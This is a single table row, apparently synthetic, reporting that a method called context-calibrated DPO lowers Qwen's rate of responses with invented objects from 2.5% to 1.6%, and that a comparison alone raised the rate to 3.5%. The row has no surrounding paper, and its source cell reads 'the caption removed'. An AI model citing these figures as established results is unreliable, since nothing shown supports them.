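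| Context-calibrated DPO | Source: the caption removed | Responses with invented objects, Qwen | 2.5% to 1.6% | Yes: the comparison alone raised the rate to 3.5% |
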